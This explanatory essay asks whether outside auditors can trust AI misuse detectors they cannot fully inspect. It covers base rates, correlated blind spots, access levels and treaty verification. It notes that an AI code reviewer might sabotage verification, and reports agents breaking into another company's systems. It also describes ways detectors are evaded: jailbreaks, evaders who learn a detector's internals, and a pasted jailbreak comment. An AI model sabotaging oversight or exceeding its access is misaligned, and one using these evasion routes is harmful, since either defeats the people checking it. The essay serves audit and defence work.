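# Can external auditors rely on AI misuse detectors they cannot fully inspect?

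## What an AI misuse detector does, and why an auditor may not see inside it

An AI misuse detector is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's activity for signs of forbidden use. The activity can be conversations with a chatbot, code, or measurements from the chips in a data centre. Companies that host large language models run detectors on their customers' traffic to catch people who want help with, for example, making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Some proposals for international agreements on AI would need a different detector, to check whether a data centre is training a new model after its owner has promised not to.

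The operator is the company or state whose AI activity is under scrutiny, and it often runs the detector too. The auditor is the outside party that has to reach a conclusion about that activity, such as an audit firm, a government institute or a treaty inspector. When an operator says that its detector found almost nothing last quarter, the auditor has to decide how far to believe it. Full inspection means having access to the detector's code, weights (the numbers fixed by training), training data and settings, and to the activity it scans, and understanding the detector well enough to predict what it will do. This would resolve much of the auditor's uncertainty, but an auditor will often get only some of that access, and even the detector's builders may not understand it that well.

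### From a conversation to a flag

Content classifiers scan the text that passes between users and a hosted model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes a system of them. Fast topical classifiers first check only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, as a request for help exploiting a software flaw would. If any of them flags the exchange, a slower model called the "safety reasoner" places Astra's response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it belongs to a high-risk category. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier runs while Astra is still writing. If it flags the text, the system stops sending output to the user until a separate check confirms or dismisses the suspicion. All of these steps are automated. An account that passes certain risk thresholds may then get a deeper automated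 review and, in some cases, a manual one, after which OpenAI can restrict or ban it.

The basic operation in many such classifiers is small. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write it out for detectors that Google DeepMind developed to spot requests for cyber-attacks. The conversation becomes a table of numbers, X. A function f, which the detector has learned from examples, turns X into a single number, and a squashing function σ brings that number between 0 and 1. The detector fires when

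σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where b is a learned constant and τ is the threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. A flag is the detector's report that an item may be misuse. Builders can also chain detectors. In one of Kramár and colleagues' designs a cheap detector has two thresholds: it passes everything below the lower one, flags everything above the upper one, and hands the uncertain middle to a large language model.

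When detectors are chained, the number of flags depends on the stage where you count them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the first stage of a system at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, escalated about 5.5% of traffic, while the whole system flagged 0.05%. An operator could therefore truthfully tell an auditor that there were about 55,000 flags per million queries, or 500.

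Chip-telemetry classifiers use hardware readings and do not process text. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built one from nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their program takes the readings once a second, summarises them over a short window, and passes the summary to 400 decision trees, whose combined vote gives a probability that the chip is training a model rather than running a finished one or doing something else, such as mining cryptocurrency. Training changes the readings because it adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's weights and takes about twice the computation of the forward pass that any use of the model requires.

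The remaining steps are the same. The detector computes a score and raises a flag if the score crosses a threshold, and then a person has to investigate. But a flag for training is weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because training is a violation only if it breaks a specific rule, such as a treaty limit on the size of training runs. The inspector still has to find out whether such a rule covers the run in question.

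### Errors when misuse is rare

A detector's miss rate is the share of real misuse that it does not flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that it does flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but adds false alarms, so the choice of threshold is a judgement about which error is worse. An auditor who accepts the operator's threshold also accepts that judgement. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because they wanted the detector almost never to flag an ordinary request. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for covert training would prefer to catch every run and accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider would not want to bother its customers.

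False alarms matter this much because of the base rate, the share of all activity that is misuse. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated running costs by assuming that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of real traffic. Suppose, then, that 100 conversations in 1,000,000 are misuse, a base rate of 0.01%, and that a detector has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

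| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,095 | about 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 9% of the flags are real (95 of 1,095). A reviewer who opened all of them would read more than ten harmless conversations for each case of misuse, even though both error rates seem acceptable. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.99%, higher than this detector's 99.9%.

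Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false flags, so nearly half of all flags would be real if the miss rate stayed the same. But raising the threshold on the same detector would probably increase the miss rate. The five missed conversations are among almost a million unflagged ones, and nothing in the flagged conversations helps locate them. The base rate in this example is invented. The rate in real traffic is hard to estimate because an operator mostly learns of misuse through the same detectors whose misses are in question.

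### Three obstacles to full inspection

Operators withhold some information that an auditor would want to see. One reason is commercial confidentiality. Cunningham and colleagues gave only illustrative running costs for their detectors because the true costs depended on confidential details of the model they were guarding. Operators also fear helping people evade detection. OpenAI published a summary of the internal safeguards report that informed its decision to launch Astra, but withheld details that it thought attackers could use. There is some evidence to support this fear. When Rahman and Tajdari let the evading side examine their chip detector's internals, the evading side's tactics escaped detection up to 94% of the time, until they retrained the detector on those tactics. Operators can still show auditors information that they withhold from the public. For example, OpenAI gave the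 private firms that attacked Astra's safeguards feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, which ordinary product access does not include.

This kind of bargaining gets harder when the detector is partly made from the model it guards. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, and a detector that reuses them needs very little extra computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried two designs. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. The other design retrains the model's last layer to classify text as harmful or not, and leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

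An auditor who received only the probe's coefficients could not compute a score, because that requires activations from the model itself. If the detector is a retrained last layer, the rest of it is the operator's own model, so handing over a working copy means handing over most of what the company sells. Even the coefficients alone can reveal part of the model's architecture. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses every layer and has one coefficient for each activation, so the number of coefficients equals the number of layers times their width. The auditor also can't ask for a copy that runs on a public model instead, because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model for this reason.

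Customer privacy can also limit an audit, even if the operator is open about the detector itself. Some customers insist that nobody keep their conversations. From June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required the company to keep prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days to support safety work. Less than three months later, Anthropic gave way to objections from business customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It now temporarily offers eligible customers zero data retention with several of these models, though its real-time classifiers still scan all traffic. A detector may therefore score a conversation that no auditor can read afterward.

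Retained records can also be more useful for finding false alarms than missed attacks. Under a 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic kept classifier scores for seven years and, for its consumer and trial services, the text of flagged exchanges for up to two years. An auditor could use such records to recheck flags and count the false ones, but a missed attack would leave a low score and perhaps no text. Chip telemetry eases the privacy problem because power and temperature readings reveal no training data or model weights, which Rahman and Tajdari present as one of its main advantages.

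Even if the operator hands over everything and every customer consents, an auditor who can read the weights may still not know what the detector will do. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested is about as transparent as a machine-learned detector gets. It is one list of coefficients, with the scores averaged over the length of the prompt. It missed about 14% of short attacks, but 70% of attacks that used known jailbreaks (wording tricks that get around a model's safeguards) and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts.

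Someone reading the code carefully might have predicted the trouble with long prompts, because averaging dilutes a short harmful passage with the harmless text around it. It is much less clear how anyone could have worked out the 70% figure from the coefficients. Small settings also matter. A more elaborate probe, which took a weighted average, missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts and raised no false alarms on long harmless ones. When the researchers replaced the average with a maximum in probes trained that way, the detector missed no attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

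This evidence is indirect. It comes from one company's detectors, and it shows that builders measured what they had not derived, but not that nobody could derive it. Still, the chip detector suggests the same thing. Each of its 400 trees is a readable series of yes-or-no questions, yet Rahman and Tajdari learned which disguises worked by running them. An auditor in this position has to rely on behavioural validation, which means judging a detector by what it does on chosen inputs instead of by reading how it works.

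### Who built it, and who runs it

The companies that run Astra and Gemini also supply the detectors around them. An auditor of these systems has to question the company's incentives, because it chose the threshold, wrote the tests and would be embarrassed by a bad result. The auditor also has to ask whether the detector being shown is the one in use.

A regulator could avoid this by training its own chip detector, since it would then know the code, the training data and the settings. It would still have reason to doubt the readings, which come from the operator's hardware. Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the operator can neither alter the counters nor feed in synthetic ones. The regulator would also have to keep the detector's internals secret, because evaders did well once they knew them.

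When two organizations build a detector together, each may hold knowledge that the other cannot see. Anthropic built a detector for conversations about nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the US nuclear arsenal. The NNSA could not share everything it knew about weapons, and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations. So the NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive, Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, and the two tested it on synthetic prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The detector caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

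Those percentages fit together only if roughly a quarter of the prompts were harmless. If the test used some 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise no false alarms on them nearly half the time. On the million conversations in the table, the same rate would produce about 10,000 false flags. In live use, the detector raised false alarms on conversations about nuclear weapons in news from the Middle East. An auditor of a joint detector can question both partners, but neither had both the weapons knowledge and the conversations.

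FedScoop also reports a company spokesperson's claim that other AI developers could easily adopt the tool. A developer that did so would be running a third party's detector on traffic its builders had never seen. The developer could tell an auditor little about how the detector was developed, and the builders could not say how well it works on that traffic.

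## What must be shown before a silent detector counts as evidence

An operator's report that its detector found no misuse last quarter would be true whether nobody misused the system or somebody did and the detector missed it. The report is evidence of good behaviour only to the extent that the detector would probably have flagged misuse. The auditor therefore has to work out how the detector would have responded to misuse, even though none is known to have occurred.

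*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it may need a lot of evidence of different kinds to show that it lacks one. Inspectors usually start from declarations, because they can check a list of data centres item by item and search separately for anything missing from it. A violation is also easier to rule out if it would use up something inspectors can count. If a state has a known number of chips and can account for most of their working hours, not much computing power remains for a secret training run.

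An auditor can't find misuse in chatbot conversations by subtracting expected computing use from the total, because a harmful request takes about as much computing as a harmless one of the same length. The auditor therefore has to depend on the detector to recognise misuse.

### Writing a claim that could turn out false

Suppose a company that hosts chatbots says it found no attempts to make biological weapons. Before testing anything, the auditor and the company have to agree on what that claim means. The wording below is invented, but each row settles a point they could otherwise dispute later.

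| To settle | Too loose to test | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | "Bioweapons" | Requests for step-by-step help in producing any agent on an agreed list |
| Activity | "Our platform" | All traffic to the named models, including customers whose conversations the company does not keep |
| Period | "Recently" | 1 July to 30 September |
| Scale | "Any attempt" | Any customer who sends at least 100 such requests |
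| Miss rate | "Very low" | At most a 5% chance that such a customer causes no flag that a reviewer confirms |
| Confidence | "We are confident" | 95%, by a method of calculation chosen in advance |

The miss rate here is per customer, which can be very different from a detector's miss rate on single requests. The row also specifies a confirmed flag, so the company can't choose which stage of a chain of classifiers to count.

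Confidence is easy to confuse with the miss rate, which is a property of the detector. Confidence depends on how good the evidence about that rate is. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, set out two meanings of confidence for software in general. In the classical sense, 95% confidence that a failure rate is below some limit means that a program worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. In the Bayesian sense, the assessor starts with beliefs about the failure rate, updates them on the test results, and ends up 95% sure that the rate is below the limit. Most readers of an audit will probably assume the Bayesian meaning, which depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, so the auditor should say which meaning applies. The chosen confidence level also affects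 how many test cases the audit needs.

The company and the auditor must settle all of this before the first test. Otherwise, a company whose detector performed as unevenly as Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe could wait for the results, define misuse as short attacks only, and truthfully report a low miss rate. The two sides should also write down which result would make the auditor reject the claim, or a bad result will just lead to an argument over whether the test cases were fair.

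The maximum acceptable miss rate is a separate choice, and partly a political one. Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable.

### A classifier that the inspected state cannot read

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a detector for two sides that trust each other very little. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. An appendix describes "inference classifiers", where inference means running a finished model.

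State X builds a classifier that recognises content forbidden by an agreement. State Y runs it on all the inputs and outputs of its AI models. Y can check that the classifier sends X only a small amount of information, such as "permitted" or "not permitted", which protects Y's secrets. But Y can't read the classifier or see its verdicts, since either would help Y's engineers find forbidden requests that the classifier misses. Content marked "not permitted" can go to further inspection, for example by a multinational committee using computers with no outside connection. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the classifier would take one to two years to develop and could probably run for less than 10% of the cost of running the models it checks.

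This reverses the usual position of an auditor, because X has the detector's code, weights and training data but none of the traffic. X no longer has to worry that the operator built a lenient detector. But X still doesn't know how often the classifier misses violations in Y's traffic, which X has never seen and may have had to guess at when assembling the training data. Y has to worry that the verdicts will leak secrets. A classifier that returns one bit for each of a million items returns a million bits in total, and X could have designed it to encode secrets in them, so Y would presumably want a cap on the total.

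The agreement also needs a rule that a classifier can apply. Scher and Thiergart note that a ban on all cybersecurity content would be easier to enforce than a ban on content used for offensive operations. A company testing its own network and a criminal attacking it may ask a model the same question, and Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone could tell the two requests apart without knowing the context. If experts can't sort the test cases by reading them, nobody can measure the classifier's miss rate for offensive use. A ban on all cybersecurity content is testable, but it would also prohibit a lot of legitimate work.

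Auditors also need evidence that all the traffic reaches the classifier. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, monitoring every copy of a deployed model is difficult but may be feasible if a small number of data centres can keep the weights from being stolen. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines one possible check, in which inspectors record a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a site, and the operator later shows that its declared work accounts for that data.

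Scher and Thiergart argue that the classifier may be able to miss most violating requests and still work. They reason that an effective violation will probably take many requests, and that discovering even one would expose a serious breach of the treaty.

Harack and colleagues make it a condition that somebody checks the flagged requests. They call this critical because the classifier will probably make mistakes, but concede that it may be hard to do without leaking secrets. Human inspectors are an obvious choice, but their memories can't be erased afterward. Harack and colleagues sketch a procedure in which assessors work in a neutral data centre that both sides monitor, see only material that the inspected state has agreed to show, and send out a single bit for each judgement. The assessors might then have to accept a ban of some years on working for any state or major AI company. In the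 most extreme version, the assessors would live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most scenarios.

This makes each flag hard to check. The inspected state could also avoid being caught by refusing to show the one conversation that would incriminate it. The claim should therefore include a rule, set in advance, for how to count a flag that nobody was allowed to review.

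### What the silence is worth

Suppose that a violation consists of n requests, which together make up a campaign, and that the classifier has a chance c of flagging each one. If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

With c at 5% and n at 100, this comes to 99.4%. A classifier that misses 19 requests out of 20 would miss every request in only about one campaign in 170. So on these assumptions, Scher and Thiergart are right by a wide margin.

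The chance that the detector flags a campaign depends on how many requests the campaign involves. With 10 requests the chance is only 40%, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. A state that uses AI for months of forbidden research would quickly pass 59 requests, but someone who needs help with one missing step in making a pathogen might not. An auditor should ask people who know the work how many requests the misuse would take, and include that estimate in the claim.

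Independence is a much bigger assumption. Suppose that Y's engineers write all their requests in a technical shorthand that X's classifier never met in training. The first request gets through, and the next 99 get through for the same reason. The campaign is in a blind spot, a kind of misuse that the detector misses consistently. If b is the chance that a whole campaign lies in a blind spot, the chance of complete silence during a violation becomes

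b + (1 − b)(1 − c)ⁿ

If b is 30%, the classifier catches the campaign about 70% of the time.

Bayes' rule converts this into a level of suspicion:

odds of a violation after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if there is a violation ÷ chance of silence if there is none)

Silence here means that no flag survived review. If reviewers clear every false alarm, the probability of silence when the state is innocent is 1. For an inspector who starts with a 10% suspicion (odds of 1 to 9), silence reduces the suspicion to about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,500, if the requests are independent. With a 30% chance of a blind spot, the suspicion falls only to about 3.3%, or 1 in 30.

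Part of that difference could come from the classifier's lower average catch rate, which the blind spot reduces from 5% to 3.5%. The table separates this part from the rest.

| Chance of a blind spot | Catch rate outside it | Average catch rate | Chance of a flag in 100 requests | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 99.4% | 0.07% |
| 0% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 97.2% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 5% | 3.5% | 69.6% | 3.3% |
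| 30% | 50% | 35% | 70.0% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 89.5% | 1.2% |

Two of these classifiers each catch 3.5% of requests on average, but silence from the one with the possible blind spot leaves about ten times as much suspicion. Raising that classifier's catch rate tenfold outside the blind spot hardly reduces this suspicion. Lowering the chance of a blind spot from 30% to 10% reduces it far more, even though the average catch rate only rises to 4.5%. In a long campaign, correlated misses therefore matter more than the average miss rate. In a short campaign, the catch rate outside the blind spot can make a large difference. With five requests and a 30% chance of a blind spot, raising that rate from 5% to 50% would raise the chance of a flag from 16% to 68%.

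Waiting doesn't solve the problem either, because with b at 30% the suspicion can't fall below 3.2%, however many requests pass without an alert. If the state kept using the same disguise, three more quarters without an alert would add almost no evidence to the first. An inspector who treated the four quarters as separate tests would then calculate a suspicion of about 0.1%, which is far too low.

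The same applies to reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers recognised only a random half of the real violations among the flags, they would still discover a campaign outside any blind spot 92% of the time. But if they all failed to recognise the same disguise, that would be another blind spot.

The 10% and 30% are assumptions, and an auditor may have little basis for choosing either. But assuming independence means setting b to zero, which is also an assumption and seems much harder to defend.

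### Misses that come in runs

Salako and Zhao study a milder form of the problem, a partial blind spot, in safety software such as the program that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Engineers often test these programs on a random series of demands and assume that the results are independent. But the inputs that make a program fail can be close together, so a real sequence of inputs may include many of them and cause several failures in a row.

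Their model has two parameters, the overall chance x that the program fails on a demand and the chance λ that one failure follows another. If λ equals x, the failures are independent. For a misuse detector, a failure is a missed request, so the chance of missing all n requests is the chance of missing the first multiplied by the chance of each further miss:

x · λⁿ⁻¹

Suppose a detector misses 95% of requests overall, and let λ be the chance that it misses a request in a campaign after missing all the earlier ones. If λ is also 95%, the detector misses every request in a 100-request campaign 0.6% of the time. That rises to 35% if λ is 99%, and to 86% if λ is 99.9%. Because the overall miss rate is the same in all three cases, an auditor who measured it with unrelated test requests could not tell these detectors apart. The auditor would need tests that imitate a whole campaign.

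Clustered failures can also make a clean test record misleading. A program that fails on 10% of demands has about a 0.003% chance of passing 100 independent tests, but a 90% chance if a failure is always followed by another failure and a success by another success. Salako and Zhao ask assessors how likely they think it is that the results are correlated, then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with their answers. From a worked example of a nuclear protection system, they conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Their software doesn't face an opponent, but a state that wants to break an agreement will look for the kinds of requests the detector misses and keep making them, so I wouldn't expect the detector's failures to be less clustered than the software's.

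Random sampling avoids part of this problem. Harack and colleagues argue that if a developer split a forbidden training run into a thousand small jobs, inspectors could catch it by testing a random selection of small jobs. If they picked 1% of all such jobs, they would have a better than 99.99% chance of picking at least one of the thousand. Independence is a safe assumption here because the inspectors make the random selection themselves, but it applies only to which jobs they pick. If their test can't distinguish any piece of the run from ordinary work, they could examine all thousand and find nothing.

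Unscanned activity has the same effect as a blind spot. Harack and colleagues imagine a foolproof system that covers 80% of a state's hardware, and ask how worried the other side should be about the rest. A state that knows which machines are uncovered can put all its violations there, whereas a hundred violations spread at random would almost never all land in the uncovered 20%. When estimating b, the auditor should therefore include the chance that the campaign never reached the detector.

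A second source of evidence can help a lot if it fails for different reasons. Suppose an employee would report a violation half the time, whether or not the classifier could recognise it. If the classifier has a 30% chance of a blind spot, silence from both would lower the inspector's suspicion from 10% to about 1.7%, compared with 3.3% for the classifier alone. Another classifier trained on the same examples might add very little.

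### AI reviewers for research code

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) applies a similar idea to computer code. An agreement to halt the development of more capable AI would probably have to restrict research as well as chips, because better algorithms can make up for limited computing power. One of the paper's 28 mechanisms is an AI reviewer that screens all production and research code at organisations likely to do restricted research, such as today's AI companies. It might also read experiment logs and research documents. Human inspectors would receive only findings relevant to compliance, for example that a piece of code implements a new training algorithm, so the company's other secrets would stay private.

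Scher considers automated code review and monitoring of AI traffic the best methods for declared organisations, but offers no test results for an automated reviewer. Scher also warns that outside inspectors would have to verify that the right review happens every time, and that the reviewer might be open to jailbreaks, lack the necessary skill, or try to sabotage the verification.

Some of these faults would do more damage than others. If the reviewer missed half of all violations at random, it would still catch almost any project that submitted dozens of them. A jailbreak is worse, because a developer who finds a comment that makes the reviewer approve forbidden code can paste it into every file. Sabotage could be worse still, since the reviewer might work perfectly on everything except the code that matters. Even a lack of skill may not produce random errors, because the reviewer has to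 recognise new research methods, which are the least likely to resemble its training data. Companies already use AI tools to review code, but these mostly look for bugs and security flaws, so a good record at that is weak evidence that a reviewer can detect restricted research.

Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement would ban, and until somebody decides, nobody can state a miss rate for the reviewer. The paper also makes a related proposal that inspectors review training runs on monitored chips to confirm that every algorithm in them is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. This kind of review would be easier to test. Testers could remove a known method from the reviewer's reference list, submit code that uses it, and see whether the reviewer flags it as new. That would give a miss rate, but only for methods that people have already invented.

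The reviewer's silence would also be evidence only about the code it receives. Scher cites Barnett's estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. The reviewer's silence could support the claim that the code a company submitted during a given period contained no restricted research. To support the same claim about a whole country, inspectors would need evidence about undeclared computers.

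## Choosing what access to ask for, and what inspection would reveal

Once the operator and the auditor agree on a claim, the auditor has to ask for enough access to test it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators of the most advanced AI systems can often only send inputs and read outputs, and the developer decides whether they can do even that. If the auditor asks for full access, the operator may refuse to give any, but if the auditor asks for too little, it may turn out that no test result could support the claim.

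*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to retrain the system, and grey-box access covers anything in between. Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built and runs the system, such as code, documents, training data and internal test results. For a misuse detector, it helps to divide these further into six levels.

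### From a list of flags to a copy the auditor can change

At a minimum, an operator can give the auditor the detector's flags and the conversations that triggered them. The auditor can read those conversations to determine how many flags are correct, but can't tell from them how many cases of misuse the detector missed.

Scores for all activity show how close the unflagged conversations came to the threshold. The auditor can ask to read a sample of those just below it and calculate how many more flags a lower threshold would have raised. If a conversation scored above the declared threshold but wasn't flagged, the operator must have exempted it or used a different threshold. Scores don't reveal the detector's blind spots, however, because misuse it fails to recognize scores as low as a harmless request.

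Unlimited queries let the auditor test the detector with new requests instead of relying on what customers happened to do. The auditor can write 200 requests for help with an agent on the agreed list, count how many the detector flags, then rewrite the requests in technical shorthand and count again. This can uncover a weakness that no customer has exploited yet.

The auditor should query the detector directly, though. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access to a whole AI system doesn't let auditors study its input and output filters separately. Suppose an auditor sends 100 forbidden requests to a chatbot. The chatbot refuses 90 because of its own training, and the detector stops 5 of the other 10. The auditor sees 95 requests fail and may credit the detector. If somebody then finds a jailbreak that makes the chatbot answer all 100, only the detector is left to stop them, and it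 may stop just half. The auditor therefore needs more than an account on the chatbot, namely the detector's own scores, at every stage if there is a chain of classifiers.

An operator that runs the detector on the auditor's queries could also cheat by returning the detector's response to some other input. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor would notice. They trained 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they recorded the classifier's honest response and a substitute, the classifier's real response to a similar input that it placed in the opposite class. They then trained another program to act as the auditor and tell the two apart. They measured how often this program rated a random substitute as more suspicious than a random honest response, so guessing would score 50%.

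When the program received only yes-or-no answers, it stayed at about 50%, however many queries it had. Seeing the classifier's raw score raised this by 8 percentage points on average, and access to the three hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, added about 11 more. The gain from scores is a reason to ask for them even if the claim only concerns flags, but even with the hidden layers the program averaged about 69%, which is still poor for detecting lies. The setting also favoured the auditor, because the program had been trained on about 1,050 classifiers for which the researchers knew which responses were substitutes. Few auditors could assemble a collection like that. Running a copy of the detector on a machine that the operator doesn't control would be simpler.

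Settings and training data help the auditor decide what to test. If the training examples include hundreds of requests about anthrax and none about another agent on the agreed list, the auditor should test the missing agent first. The auditor can also check whether the operator's test cases were already in the training data, which would inflate the results. Settings and training data can also show what the builders intended. By querying Kramár and colleagues' detectors, an auditor might learn that they rarely raise false alarms, but not that the researchers deliberately accepted more missed attacks in return. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, warn that the same data or training procedure can produce models that behave very differently. The auditor can therefore use training data to identify possible weaknesses, but not to rule them out.

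With access to the detector's weights, an auditor can find failures faster. The weights let the auditor calculate gradients, which show how much each small change to the input would change the score, and use them to search systematically for harmful requests that the detector passes. Casper and colleagues report that gradient-based attacks on image classifiers are far more effective than blind searching. Text is harder because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found workable methods for that too.

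An auditor can use activations to find out what a detector is unable to recognise. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the chatbot's activations whether the user is liberal or conservative, that is good evidence that the chatbot doesn't do this. The same reasoning applies to a detector that works from a model's activations. If the auditor can't use them to tell a harmless laboratory procedure from a dangerous one, the detector probably can't either. If the auditor can, and the detector still misses the dangerous procedure, better training might help.

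The right to modify a copy lets the auditor test such explanations. The auditor could retrain the detector on a few dozen cases that it missed and see whether it then catches new cases of the same kind. The auditor could also use concept erasure, which *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes as removing a feature from a model's internal representation to see whether its behaviour changes. If erasing the customer's identity changed the scores, the auditor would know that the detector treats customers differently. The auditor should also keep an unmodified copy, since the modified one has different error rates.

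Operators may be more willing to grant these last two levels if the weights stay with them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors develop their own programs on a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the developer's computers. Auditors would again need a way to tell whether the results are genuine. One proposed answer is secure enclaves, hardware that isolates a program from the machine's owner. Auditors could also work at the company's offices, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible.

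After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. An auditor should therefore negotiate time, scope and the right to publish along with the level of access.

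### Reading everything around the detector

An operator that won't let auditors inspect its detector can still show them how it uses the detector. Model weights are hard to interpret, but a threshold and a list of exempted accounts are easy to read. A competent programmer can also read the ordinary software that sends conversations to the detector and acts on the results, and predict what that software will do.

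*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes access to logs, instructions to the model and configuration files as grey-box access, which an investigator can have without the weights. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) counts logs, monitoring outputs and deployment records as audit evidence alongside test results. The table gives examples of what a review of these materials could find in the system around a misuse detector.

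| What the auditor reads | Failure it could reveal | Evidence of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold history | The operator tested the detector at one threshold and ran it at a higher one | The change log gives different values for the test dates and the audited quarter |
| Exempted accounts | Some customers' conversations never reach the detector | The list includes accounts that the claim covers |
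| Routing | Attachments, some languages or the ends of long conversations skip the detector | The code has no path from them to the detector |
| Error handling | Conversations go through unscanned when the detector is slow or crashes | The log records timeouts followed by normal answers |
| Totals | Activity is missing | The model answered 1,000,000 requests, but the detector recorded 985,000 scores |
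| Flag handling | Staff close flags without reading them | Reviewers closed hundreds of flags within a second of opening them |

Some of these failures can matter far more than the detector's own errors. In the example with a million conversations, the detector caught 95 of 100 cases of misuse and raised 1,095 flags. If the company's staff had time to review only 200 flags, chosen at random, they would open about 17 of the 95. The company would then miss about 83 of the 100 cases, only 5 of them because of the detector's errors. An auditor could not discover this problem by testing the detector, even with full access to its weights.

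Cen and Alur give a real example of how much a single setting can matter. Around 2017, the formula that ranked posts in Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional content. Facebook didn't discover the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the choice or abandon it.

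Much of this review requires no access to customers' conversations, so even a company that promises not to keep them can allow it. Operators may object that a list of thresholds and exemptions would help evaders, but they can show it to the auditor in confidence. A law could also require this access. According to Tlaie and Farrell, the European Union's Digital Services Act already provides for auditors of very large online platforms to have comprehensive access to source code and relevant data.

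It makes sense to do this review first, because it takes little effort and its results could change the rest of the audit. If a tenth of the traffic skips the detector, for example, the company's claim about all traffic is already doubtful. But a clean review only shows that conversations reach the detector and that people act on its flags, and the detector could still fail to recognise misuse.

### Are queries enough?

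Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't rely on queries alone. There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones to try, and the usual test sets have failed to reveal both jailbreaks and backdoors, the latter being hidden mechanisms that change a model's behaviour on certain inputs. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about untried inputs.

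Cen and Alur call query access the minimum that an audit needs. Their main reason is that it tests the actual model, whereas the same training data, procedure or architecture could produce many different models. It also exposes few trade secrets and lets auditors try situations that haven't happened yet. Because it doesn't depend on how a model works inside, auditors can use the same tests on different companies' models, or on one model before and after a redesign.

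Cen and Alur say that the minimum access is sometimes insufficient. The two papers differ more on what auditors should ask for by default. Casper and colleagues want white-box and outside-the-box access whenever an audit calls for close scrutiny. Cen and Alur want auditors to work out what evidence their question requires, and think that full access to the development process is often unnecessary.

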